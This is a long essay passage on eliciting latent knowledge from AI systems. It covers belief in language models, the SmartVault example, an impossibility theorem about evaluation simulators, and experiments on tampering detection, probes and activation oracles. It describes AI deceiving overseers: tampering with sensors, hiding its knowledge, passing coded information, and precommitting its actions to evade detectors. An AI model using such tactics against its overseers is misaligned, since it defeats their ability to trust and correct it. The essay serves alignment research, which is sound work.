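If language models have no beliefs, there may be nothing to elicit. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan questioned whether they have beliefs on the grounds that a bare language model only predicts the next item in a sequence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people keep track of many truths because doing so helps them achieve that. A model might likewise keep track of truths because this improves its predictions.

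Herrmann and Levinstein nevertheless take the sceptic's third premise seriously. They propose four standards for a belief-like state, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** what researchers read from the state should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the readings should roughly obey logic and probability, and should not change when somebody rephrases a sentence.
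- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading should work for cities, numbers and people.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state when it works out its output.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a probe has detected. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Coherence alone is also a poor guide, because other properties of sentences, such as being believed by most Westerners, are fairly coherent too.

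In the vault, the dangerous rival is what a viewer of the footage would believe. A state that represented this would be accurate in easy cases, reasonably coherent, and uniform across topics. Checking how the model uses the state is the most promising way to exclude it, but only if researchers look at the right output. A model that answers to please viewers would certainly use its representation of what they believe, but the owner needs the state that the predictor uses to forecast the footage. Smolin and Wilder's test doesn't exclude this rival either, since a human simulator's answers could also fit a single degree of belief, the viewer's.

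*Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) grants that models represent the world but asks whether those representations are beliefs. A false belief is defective even if it helps the person who holds it, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The vault's predictor considers many plans that nobody will carry out, so many of its states may be more like imagining. An owner who learned only that the predictor had represented a covered lens would not know whether it expected the lens to be covered or had merely considered the possibility.

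### Attitudes without minds

Chalmers offers a way to avoid the dispute about belief. His goal is "thought logging", a running record of an AI's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. He argues that a record of active concepts would not be enough, because a system with the concepts of killing and humans active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A record of propositions without attitudes would not show whether something was the system's goal or only what it expected.

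Chalmers proposes generalised propositional attitudes to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, and nobody has to call these states a belief and a desire. He therefore rejects the premise that latent knowledge requires beliefs in the full sense. The idea has precedents, including Daniel Dennett's remark, quoted in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), that we "might as well call" a raccoon's state a belief.

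Some critics think belief and desire are crude folk notions and the wrong framework for AI. Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to replace them with better categories, but he expects those categories to include something like goals and models of the world. Others say language models are too unreliable to have beliefs. He answers that people are unreliable too, and that a model whose verdict varies with the prompt may be in a state the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". For example, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". There may be no good yes-or-no answer to whether that model believed the tower was in Rome.

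Chalmers's answer to externalism works less well for the vault. If what a state represents depends on the network's surroundings, an interpreter who sees only the network can't fully interpret the state. He suggests that descriptions are usually enough, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water". But a good replica fits "the sparkling stone on the pedestal" as well as the diamond does. The owner would need a description that included the stone's history, or an interpreter who could look outside the network.

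Generalised attitudes don't remove indeterminacy, because an attitude without a mind still has to be about something. Chalmers says that use theories, which suit abstract concepts better than information theories do, "often leave many indeterminacies". Combining the two kinds of theory should leave fewer, but he does not claim that it leaves none, and he admits that no complete theory exists. His proposal therefore answers the sceptic who says that there is nothing to interpret, but leaves open Quine's question of how many interpretations are right.

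An AI could also have many beliefs but none about diamonds. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as the one the AI's own model of the world makes most probable. They assume that the AI and its trainers divide the world into the same variables, and concede that without this assumption ELK may be hard even to define, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be about a variable that matches nothing in the AI's model.

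### Beliefs or usable information

Some alignment researchers have tried to define knowledge without mentioning belief. In a series of posts, Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, asked what it means, in terms of physics, for knowledge to build up in some region of space. A summary by Rohin Shah, posted under *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, lists four proposals and a counterexample to each:

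| Knowledge builds up in a region when | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| it comes to resemble the world | a computer file can hold a map without looking like the place |
| it carries more information about the world | light striking a rock leaves information in it |
| its digital states carry more information about the world | a video camera that never stops recording would know more than a person |
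| something acts in a way more finely adapted to its surroundings | a ship maps a coast and sinks before anyone uses the map |

Flint wanted a definition of knowledge for a practical reason. If his robot vacuum cleaner had learned a lot about human psychology, he might switch it off, but he would worry less if it had only recorded some videos of people. He wanted to find information that a machine could readily act on, and to do so by looking inside the machine, because a deceptive AI might lie about what it knows or deliberately lose bets to hide it.

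The vault's owner often doesn't need such a definition. If somebody could decode the light that had struck a rock on the vault floor, the rock would provide excellent evidence of the theft, and nobody would have to decide whether it knew anything. The owner needs a reporter whose answers depend on whether the theft happened.

Demski reaches a similar position by drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that knowing something requires believing it when it is true and not believing it when it is false. Demski drops the requirement of belief, which nobody can check directly, and asks only that the reporter's statements match the facts. People can trust the reporter if it says "the diamond is gone" when and only when that is true, with at most rare exceptions. He adds that the match must persist after training, which it does not with the human simulator. John Wentworth, whom Demski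 quotes, narrows the question further, to whether there is a screen in front of the camera. Wentworth thought that answering questions in ordinary language was "harder than everything else about the problem combined".

An honest answer can be wrong, as when a football referee relies on a mistaken linesman. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the best guesses of a sufficiently capable AI with enough information will be true, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. In that case, the owner could judge a reporter by whether it is right about the vault, without examining the AI's beliefs.

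Removing knowledge from the problem makes the task much larger, though. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks when they introduced ELK, but the word limits the task. The reporter has to pass on what the predictor has worked out, not discover for itself what happened in the vault. Without that limit, trainers would be asking for the truth about the vault by any means available. Setting the limit requires some notion of information that the predictor uses, even if it falls short of belief.

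### What the sceptic keeps

If the pragmatic reply succeeds, every admissible translator gives the owner the same advice about a plan, and she can act on it. The sceptic may still be right that no fact makes any one translator's account of the predictor's beliefs the correct one. That would not affect her decision about the plan, but it would matter for a decision that depends on what the predictor believes.

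Suppose the vault's AI told her that the camera was working, and she later found a photograph in front of the lens. She would retrain the AI if it had made an honest mistake and shut it down if it had lied. Whether it lied depends on what it believed when it spoke. One translator might report that the AI believed the camera was covered and another might not, even though both would have told her to reject the plan. The translators are therefore decision-equivalent when she is deciding whether to accept the plan, but not when she is deciding whether to retrain the AI or shut it down.

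Current tests of lying already depend on a choice of standard for belief. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and verified the beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply instructed to lie. A detector that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in writing. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

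The owner can also recast this question by asking whether a state that goes along with a covered lens influenced the AI's assurance, and whether it would do so again. Those answers may be enough to decide whether to keep the AI. But she chose that test of lying herself, and an AI that passes it might count as lying under a different reasonable test. She can check a report about the diamond by opening the vault, but she has no similar way to check a report about a belief.

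## Whether acceptable answers can be obtained in practice

Even if the owner stops asking what the AI really believes and wants only a reporter whose answers she can act on, someone still has to train that reporter. The pragmatic reply makes many different reporters acceptable, but the human simulator is not one of them. When a thief has taken the diamond and left a perfect picture of it, the human simulator answers "The diamond is safe", which is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that trainers who reward only answers cannot be certain of avoiding such a reporter.

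### The weather reporter

Their proof uses causal influence diagrams, which resemble Bayes nets but have three kinds of node. Chance nodes describe the world, decision nodes stand for an AI's choices, and utility nodes hold its reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the AI sees that variable when it chooses. Such variables are observable for the AI, and all others are latent for it. Variables can likewise be observable or latent for the people training it.

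In the running example, an AI answers questions about the weather. It receives a question *Q* and a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed measurements, and it chooses an answer *D*. Sunshine, *Y*, influences the measurements, but nobody measures it. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but they have no way to check one about sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from *Y* to the reward.

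Friedl and colleagues therefore add an evaluator, *E*, which may be a person or a machine. The evaluator works out the most probable value of the variable from what it can observe, and the AI gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. They define an agent as a rule that supplies a way of answering for every set of conditions, such as reports from a hotter country or from a station with a jammed wind gauge. A robustly capable agent gets the highest expected reward under every set of conditions. An honest agent always gives the answer that is most probable under its own model of the world, whereas an evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. The human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

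Every question in this set-up names exactly one variable. The AI and its developers share the same list of variables, and each variable has a definite value. For example, the sun was either shining or not. There would be nothing on which rival translation manuals could differ, so indeterminacy cannot be causing the failure.

### An evaluator who makes no mistakes in training

Suppose the evaluator sees only the temperature and the rainfall, and that all the training reports come from a grassland where every warm, dry day is sunny. Later the AI receives reports from a desert. Dust blocks the sun there on windy days, but most warm, dry days are calm and sunny, so "sunny" is a sensible guess for someone who can't see the wind gauge.

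| Warm, dry, windy day | Grassland (training) | Desert (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Sunny | Not sunny |
| Honest agent's answer | Sunny | Not sunny |
| Evaluator's best guess | Sunny | Sunny |
| Evaluation simulator's answer | Sunny | Sunny |

The impossibility theorem covers every case of this kind. It assumes that the evaluator is always right in training, that it would be wrong under some other conditions, and that the training method is indifferent between agents that do perfectly in training. Such a method may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof has five steps:

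1. Define two goals. One rewards the most probable true answer, and the other rewards whatever answer the evaluator would give.
2. In training the evaluator is always right, so exactly the same ways of answering are optimal for both goals.
3. Take an agent that pursues the second goal with full competence under all conditions. By step 2, its training record is perfect by the standard of the first goal too.
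4. The method is indifferent between agents with perfect records, so it may produce this one.
5. Under the conditions in which the evaluator is wrong, this agent repeats the evaluator's mistake.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues define this by what the developers know, so it holds if, for all the developers can tell, training may produce either agent. The theorem would not apply if someone could show that gradient descent is strongly biased toward honest agents. "May" also specifies no probability, so the result is compatible with honest agents emerging 99 times in 100. The proof mostly makes the original argument about the SmartVault more precise, including by clarifying which difficulties the proof doesn't rely on.

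A more tolerant standard of correctness would not help. Even if the owner accepted either answer about borderline days of thin cloud, the evaluation simulator would still have a perfect record in the grassland and report sunshine during a dust storm.

Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for an evaluator who does make mistakes in training. If the mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, if some training reports came from the desert, the AI could predict from the wind when the evaluator would be wrong, and an honest agent would lose reward on those days. Random slips don't have this effect. If the evaluator presses the wrong button on 1% of days, its most probable verdict is still the true one, so honesty remains the best policy. The 30 mislabelled video clips in the earlier example therefore favour the human simulator only if the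 AI can predict from the clips which ones people will get wrong.

The stronger result has more conditions, holding for almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward in which the best policy depends on how the world works and the AI's answer influences nothing else that affects its reward. It therefore does not cover an AI whose answers change what happens in the vault. Full capability is also an idealisation that real networks only approach. Both results concern training based only on the AI's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback based on a model's internals might do better.

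### Sensors the AI never has to predict

An obvious remedy is to let evaluators see more. The owner could install a second set of sensors, never ask the predictor to forecast their readings, and show those readings to evaluators before they label a case. A hidden seismograph might detect a theft that fools the main camera.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a human simulator that predicts the readings of all the sensors and reports what a person would conclude from them. The AI may notice the extra sensors, or guess where they are from where the owner has put sensors before. It can also make some errors and still succeed, because when in doubt it can predict what a sensor would show and how a person would interpret it. Held-out sensors do reduce the number of thefts that would fool the person labelling, but they don't help to select between the two reporters, since the simulator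 now imitates a better-informed person. In the diagram, they add arrows into *E*, and the theorem still applies if *E* would still be wrong in some conditions.

The owner could instead train a model to predict any sensor's reading from its description, and then ask about sensors she never built. Every training example would come from a sensor that exists. Given a description of a sensor that doesn't exist, the model might infer that the entry was false and predict whatever usually follows false entries. And if the vault's AI seeks out sensors to tamper with, it would have tampered with this one too had it been built, so the tampered reading may be the correct prediction.

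She might also look for an experiment that exposes the fraud afterwards, such as X-raying the vault. An experiment designed by an AI could manufacture suspicious evidence as well as reveal it, so she might trust only short experiments, on the theory that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than creating new tampering. ARC imagines an AI that can spend 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering that takes *N* steps to undo. A 200-step job then takes 10 steps to expose. But a 2,200-step job takes 210, which is longer than a fresh 200-step job, so the most thoroughly doctored vault would pass her test. (ARC's own example is a job of 1,100 steps, but by its formula this takes only 100 steps to undo, too few to make the point.)

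### Proposals that look inside the predictor

Trainers can also reward a reporter for how it uses the predictor's internal state. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals, each with a case in which it would fail:

- Reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes but the footage doesn't. A bad reporter can treat the state as a source of random numbers and use it to pick one of the stories a viewer would find believable.
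- Penalise sudden jumps. If a thief raises a screen in front of the lens faster and faster, the human simulator's answer flips once the movement falls between two frames, while the direct translator's hardly changes. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to one is then a small change in the state and a large one in the world, and honest translation jumps as well.
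- Penalise reporters for reading many parts of the predictor. Sometimes it takes fewer parts to work out what a viewer will believe than what is true.
- Reward answers that help a second AI reconstruct the predictor's state. The reporter can pass on information in code, through its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

ARC gave prizes to 32 proposals because breaking them took some further pessimistic assumption about the world.

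### Diamonds in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into a test for real models. Each example is a short Python program in which the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector takes up to four actions and a robber up to five. Three measurements follow: the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints its contents. A robber can replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, and somebody can rewrite the vault's code so that it always reports a diamond's shine.

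The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements and then tried to turn it into a detector. They had 5,000 trusted programs, simple enough that the measurements were all positive only if the diamond was there, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements were positive but the diamond was gone. The detector had to separate these fakes from the real successes without any labelled fakes. The researchers scored it by AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

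One of the better methods uses failed attempts at tampering. When a robber fakes a diamond's shine but not its hardness, the measurements disagree, which shows that something is wrong. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, then checked which of the apparent successes resembled them. The method relies on successful tampering having something in common with failed tampering. ARC had already described a case in which it wouldn't. An AI commits itself to its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts its power if it departs from them. Any variation on its plan then produces no tampering, so there are no failed attempts to learn from.

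On the vault programs, four methods beat the baselines, which fine-tuned the model on the measurements. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the methods came to the ceiling, a probe trained on the right answers. They write in one place that no method came close, and in another that the four nearly matched it. The methods did less well on the other three datasets. One consists of stories in which an AI either makes a profit or deceives its auditors, and there the best method improved on the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling. In another, the task was to spot functions that pass their tests but are wrong, and no method significantly improved on the baselines. The model also predicted the measurements less well there, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual test results compared with 0.97 on the vault programs.

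Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering by hand and did not try to find programs that would evade the detector, so their scores apply to ordinary fakes, not to those that a search over a million plans would select.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose outputs can contradict their knowledge. They fine-tuned 8 models on each of 12 tasks, so that a model answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made a systematic mistake when "Bob" did. On the addition task, for example, the model accepts sums whose first digit is one too high when the prompt contains "Bob", such as 23 + 45 = 78.

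They then trained simple probes on the activations from Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. On Alice's questions, a probe that detects the truth scores the same as one that detects what the model is about to output, so the experiment is a small version of the choice between two reporters. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and one trained with the right answers on Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores, and it recovered more with more capable base models.

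Probes on a network's middle layers usually followed the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed the output instead. On two tasks the models barely learned Bob's mistakes, so a mistake can be learnable in the theorem's sense and still be hard for a real network to learn.

Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection, fitting a detector to Alice's easy questions and using it to flag Bob's hard ones. Their best detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.95. Two years later, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested a wide variety of detectors and found none that was effective across all models and tasks.

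Even an AUROC of 0.95 may not be good enough, depending on where the plans come from. Suppose the detector's scores for sound and tampered plans follow two bell curves of equal width. At that AUROC, a detector set to catch 90% of tampered plans will also flag about 15% of sound ones. If 10% of all plans involve tampering, about 1.3% of those that pass will, which is below the owner's threshold of 4.8%. But in the earlier example, where the search's top scorers were 100 tampered plans and 20 sound ones, 10 tampered plans and 17 sound ones would pass. The owner would face a 37% chance of tampering and should reject the winner.

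The test for these probes was also fairly easy. Bob's arithmetic follows a rule that no person believes, so a probe could pass by following what people believe instead of the model's output.

### Three challenges for training without labels

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for that in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared two kinds of method for use when nobody can label the hard cases. Easy-to-hard methods train on easy questions with known answers, as the trainers do in the SmartVault. Unsupervised methods use no known answers. One of them, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its denial receive confident, opposite scores. Such methods had done well on standard tests, but Canavan and colleagues suspected that the tests were too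 easy.

Their first challenge was to add something more conspicuous than truth. They gave the model pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and mentioned in the prompt that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Given political statements, almost every method sorted them by political leaning, even when the prompt asked which were factually correct. The result with the character's opinion is the most worrying for the vault, because a human simulator reports roughly what somebody in the story believes.

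The second was to use lopsided training data, since real logs contain few attacks. The task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. No method that used these sets scored above 0.75. An easy-to-hard probe, trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

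For the third, the researchers mixed the maths problems with political opinions, which have no agreed right answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and noncommittal about the politics. They measured how much of the total spread in scores came from the maths, which would be 50% for a method equally confident about both. Every method trained without the right answers scored below 60%. According to a summary of the work (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*), one method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. This is a problem for narrow elicitation, where the owner protects herself against strange futures by asking whether it is clear that people are alive and rejecting anything short of a plain yes. She can't do that with a reporter that is as sure of matters of opinion as it is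 of arithmetic.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining up to 256 probes, which helped in some cases but not reliably. Their ensembles took weighted sums of the probes' scores, sometimes with weights that favoured agreement with the majority. They did not test a different kind of rule, under which one alarm is enough to stop a plan.

### Putting questions to the activations

Since 2024 researchers have also built reporters that answer in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. These oracles matched or beat earlier interpretability methods at tasks such as finding out what a model was hiding.

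It is harder to tell how an oracle arrives at its answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text the model was reading and answers from that, as anyone with the text could. A human simulator works in much the same way, since it works out what an observer would see and draws the conclusions the observer would draw. Bauer and colleagues tried to prevent text inversion by writing questions about the later part of a model's reasoning that would be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part. With this and other changes, their oracle's score on a new set of tests, adjusted for guessing, rose from 0.244 to 0.435.

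Oracles also make things up. In one test, an oracle had to name a secret word from the activations of a model trained to give hints about the word without using it. It was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers given at least eight times, 94.3% of those were right, but this meant discarding about four-fifths of the cases. An owner might accept that if she can reject any plan on which the oracle's answers are inconsistent. In another test, an earlier oracle answered "No" to nearly everything, so its answers were no better than chance. But the strength of its preference for "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so it carried information that the answers alone did not show.

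*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles fine-tuned on the activations of models with a secret word can develop a blind spot for the concept they are supposed to reveal. Other researchers have tried to avoid using a separate oracle. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report on it, and *MechELK* (2026) locates and then amplifies the relevant internal features. MechELK identified the hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive.

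Examining a model's internals isn't always the best way to uncover a secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, recovered the secret word both with and without access to the internals. A larger study later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), trained models to use a fact, such as that the user is a woman, while denying that they knew it. The techniques that performed best in every setting needed no access to internals. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply, and the model revealed the secret as it continued. But these models had learned to withhold something they could easily put into words, whereas the SmartVault's predictor may never have learned to put the theft into words.

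*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes a case that looks more like the vault. The experimenters altered a model's answer while it was still writing it. All 19 models tested assigned lower probabilities to the text that followed, so the change registered somewhere in each model. Almost none of the models reported it, and those that remarked on something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. This doesn't show that the models knew about the tampering and kept quiet, because an innocent typo would also have lowered the probabilities.

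### Training for a stricter judge

One recent proposal tries to make use of the evaluation simulator. If an AI is going to imitate its evaluator, the trainers could describe the evaluator in every prompt during training and describe a perfect evaluator afterwards. The AI would then give true answers by simulating the perfect evaluator.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested this by having a model judge users' proposed answers to one-digit sums. When an answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting it and *s* for agreeing with it, where *s* was the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so agreeing with a wrong answer sometimes earned a higher reward than rejecting it, and the prompt stated the value of *s*. After training, the researchers set the stated value to zero, which the model had never seen.

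| Training | Agreement with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The researchers used correct labels to train nine models that differed only in their random starting points. Six learned to follow the label and three remained as sycophantic as before, a split that the averages do not show. In a second experiment, on politically slanted articles, the method raised a measure of even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the original model had scored 82.0% before it was trained on slanted data.

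The theorem applies to this method too. Training on moderately suggestible evaluators doesn't determine whether the model will treat "a perfect evaluator" as one who knows the truth or as a strict person who can still be fooled. Both evaluators would give the same answers on one-digit sums, because a strict person can add, but different answers after a perfect theft, which would fool the strict person.

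### Answers that the experimenters already had

In all of these experiments, somebody already knew the right answer and could state it in human terms. Mallen and colleagues explain that in subjects where experts struggle, researchers would have no answers to score a method against. Experimenters usually work around this by choosing questions they can answer and giving the method the answers only to the easy ones.

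Such tests can show whether a method picks out the right one of several concepts that people already have, such as truth, political leaning or what a character believes. Choosing among these is a problem of underdetermination. None of the experiments involves a predictor whose concepts differ so much from ours that two translations of its state are equally good, so their scores are not evidence for or against Quine. The opinion questions that Canavan and colleagues mixed in with the maths come nearest, but those questions use words everyone understands and lack only an agreed answer. The tests are more informative about the narrow problem, which also concerns only things people understand. Their main gap there is that undetectable thefts are, by definition, missing from the data.

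The experimenters' knowledge can also enter less obviously, when they label the groups found by an unsupervised probe. The probe sorts statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Mallen and colleagues used Alice's correct answers to decide, and Canavan and colleagues chose the labelling that gave the higher score. A probe with its labels reversed is like Bostrom's translation program that negates every sentence. In the vault, a few easy cases would be enough to settle the labels, as long as the same labels still apply in the hard cases.

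Failure in these tests is better evidence about how a method would do in the vault than success is. If a method follows a character's opinion when the experimenters know better, the owner has no reason to trust it when nobody knows better. A method that succeeds may have relied on something the vault lacks, such as balanced data or botched attempts at tampering. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has the right answers, an inadequate method may show no sign of trouble until it fails catastrophically. For example, suppose somebody had chosen contrast-consistent search for its good results on balanced sets of maths problems, then used it on logs that were 99% safe. They would have had a poor detector, with no scores to show that it was poor.
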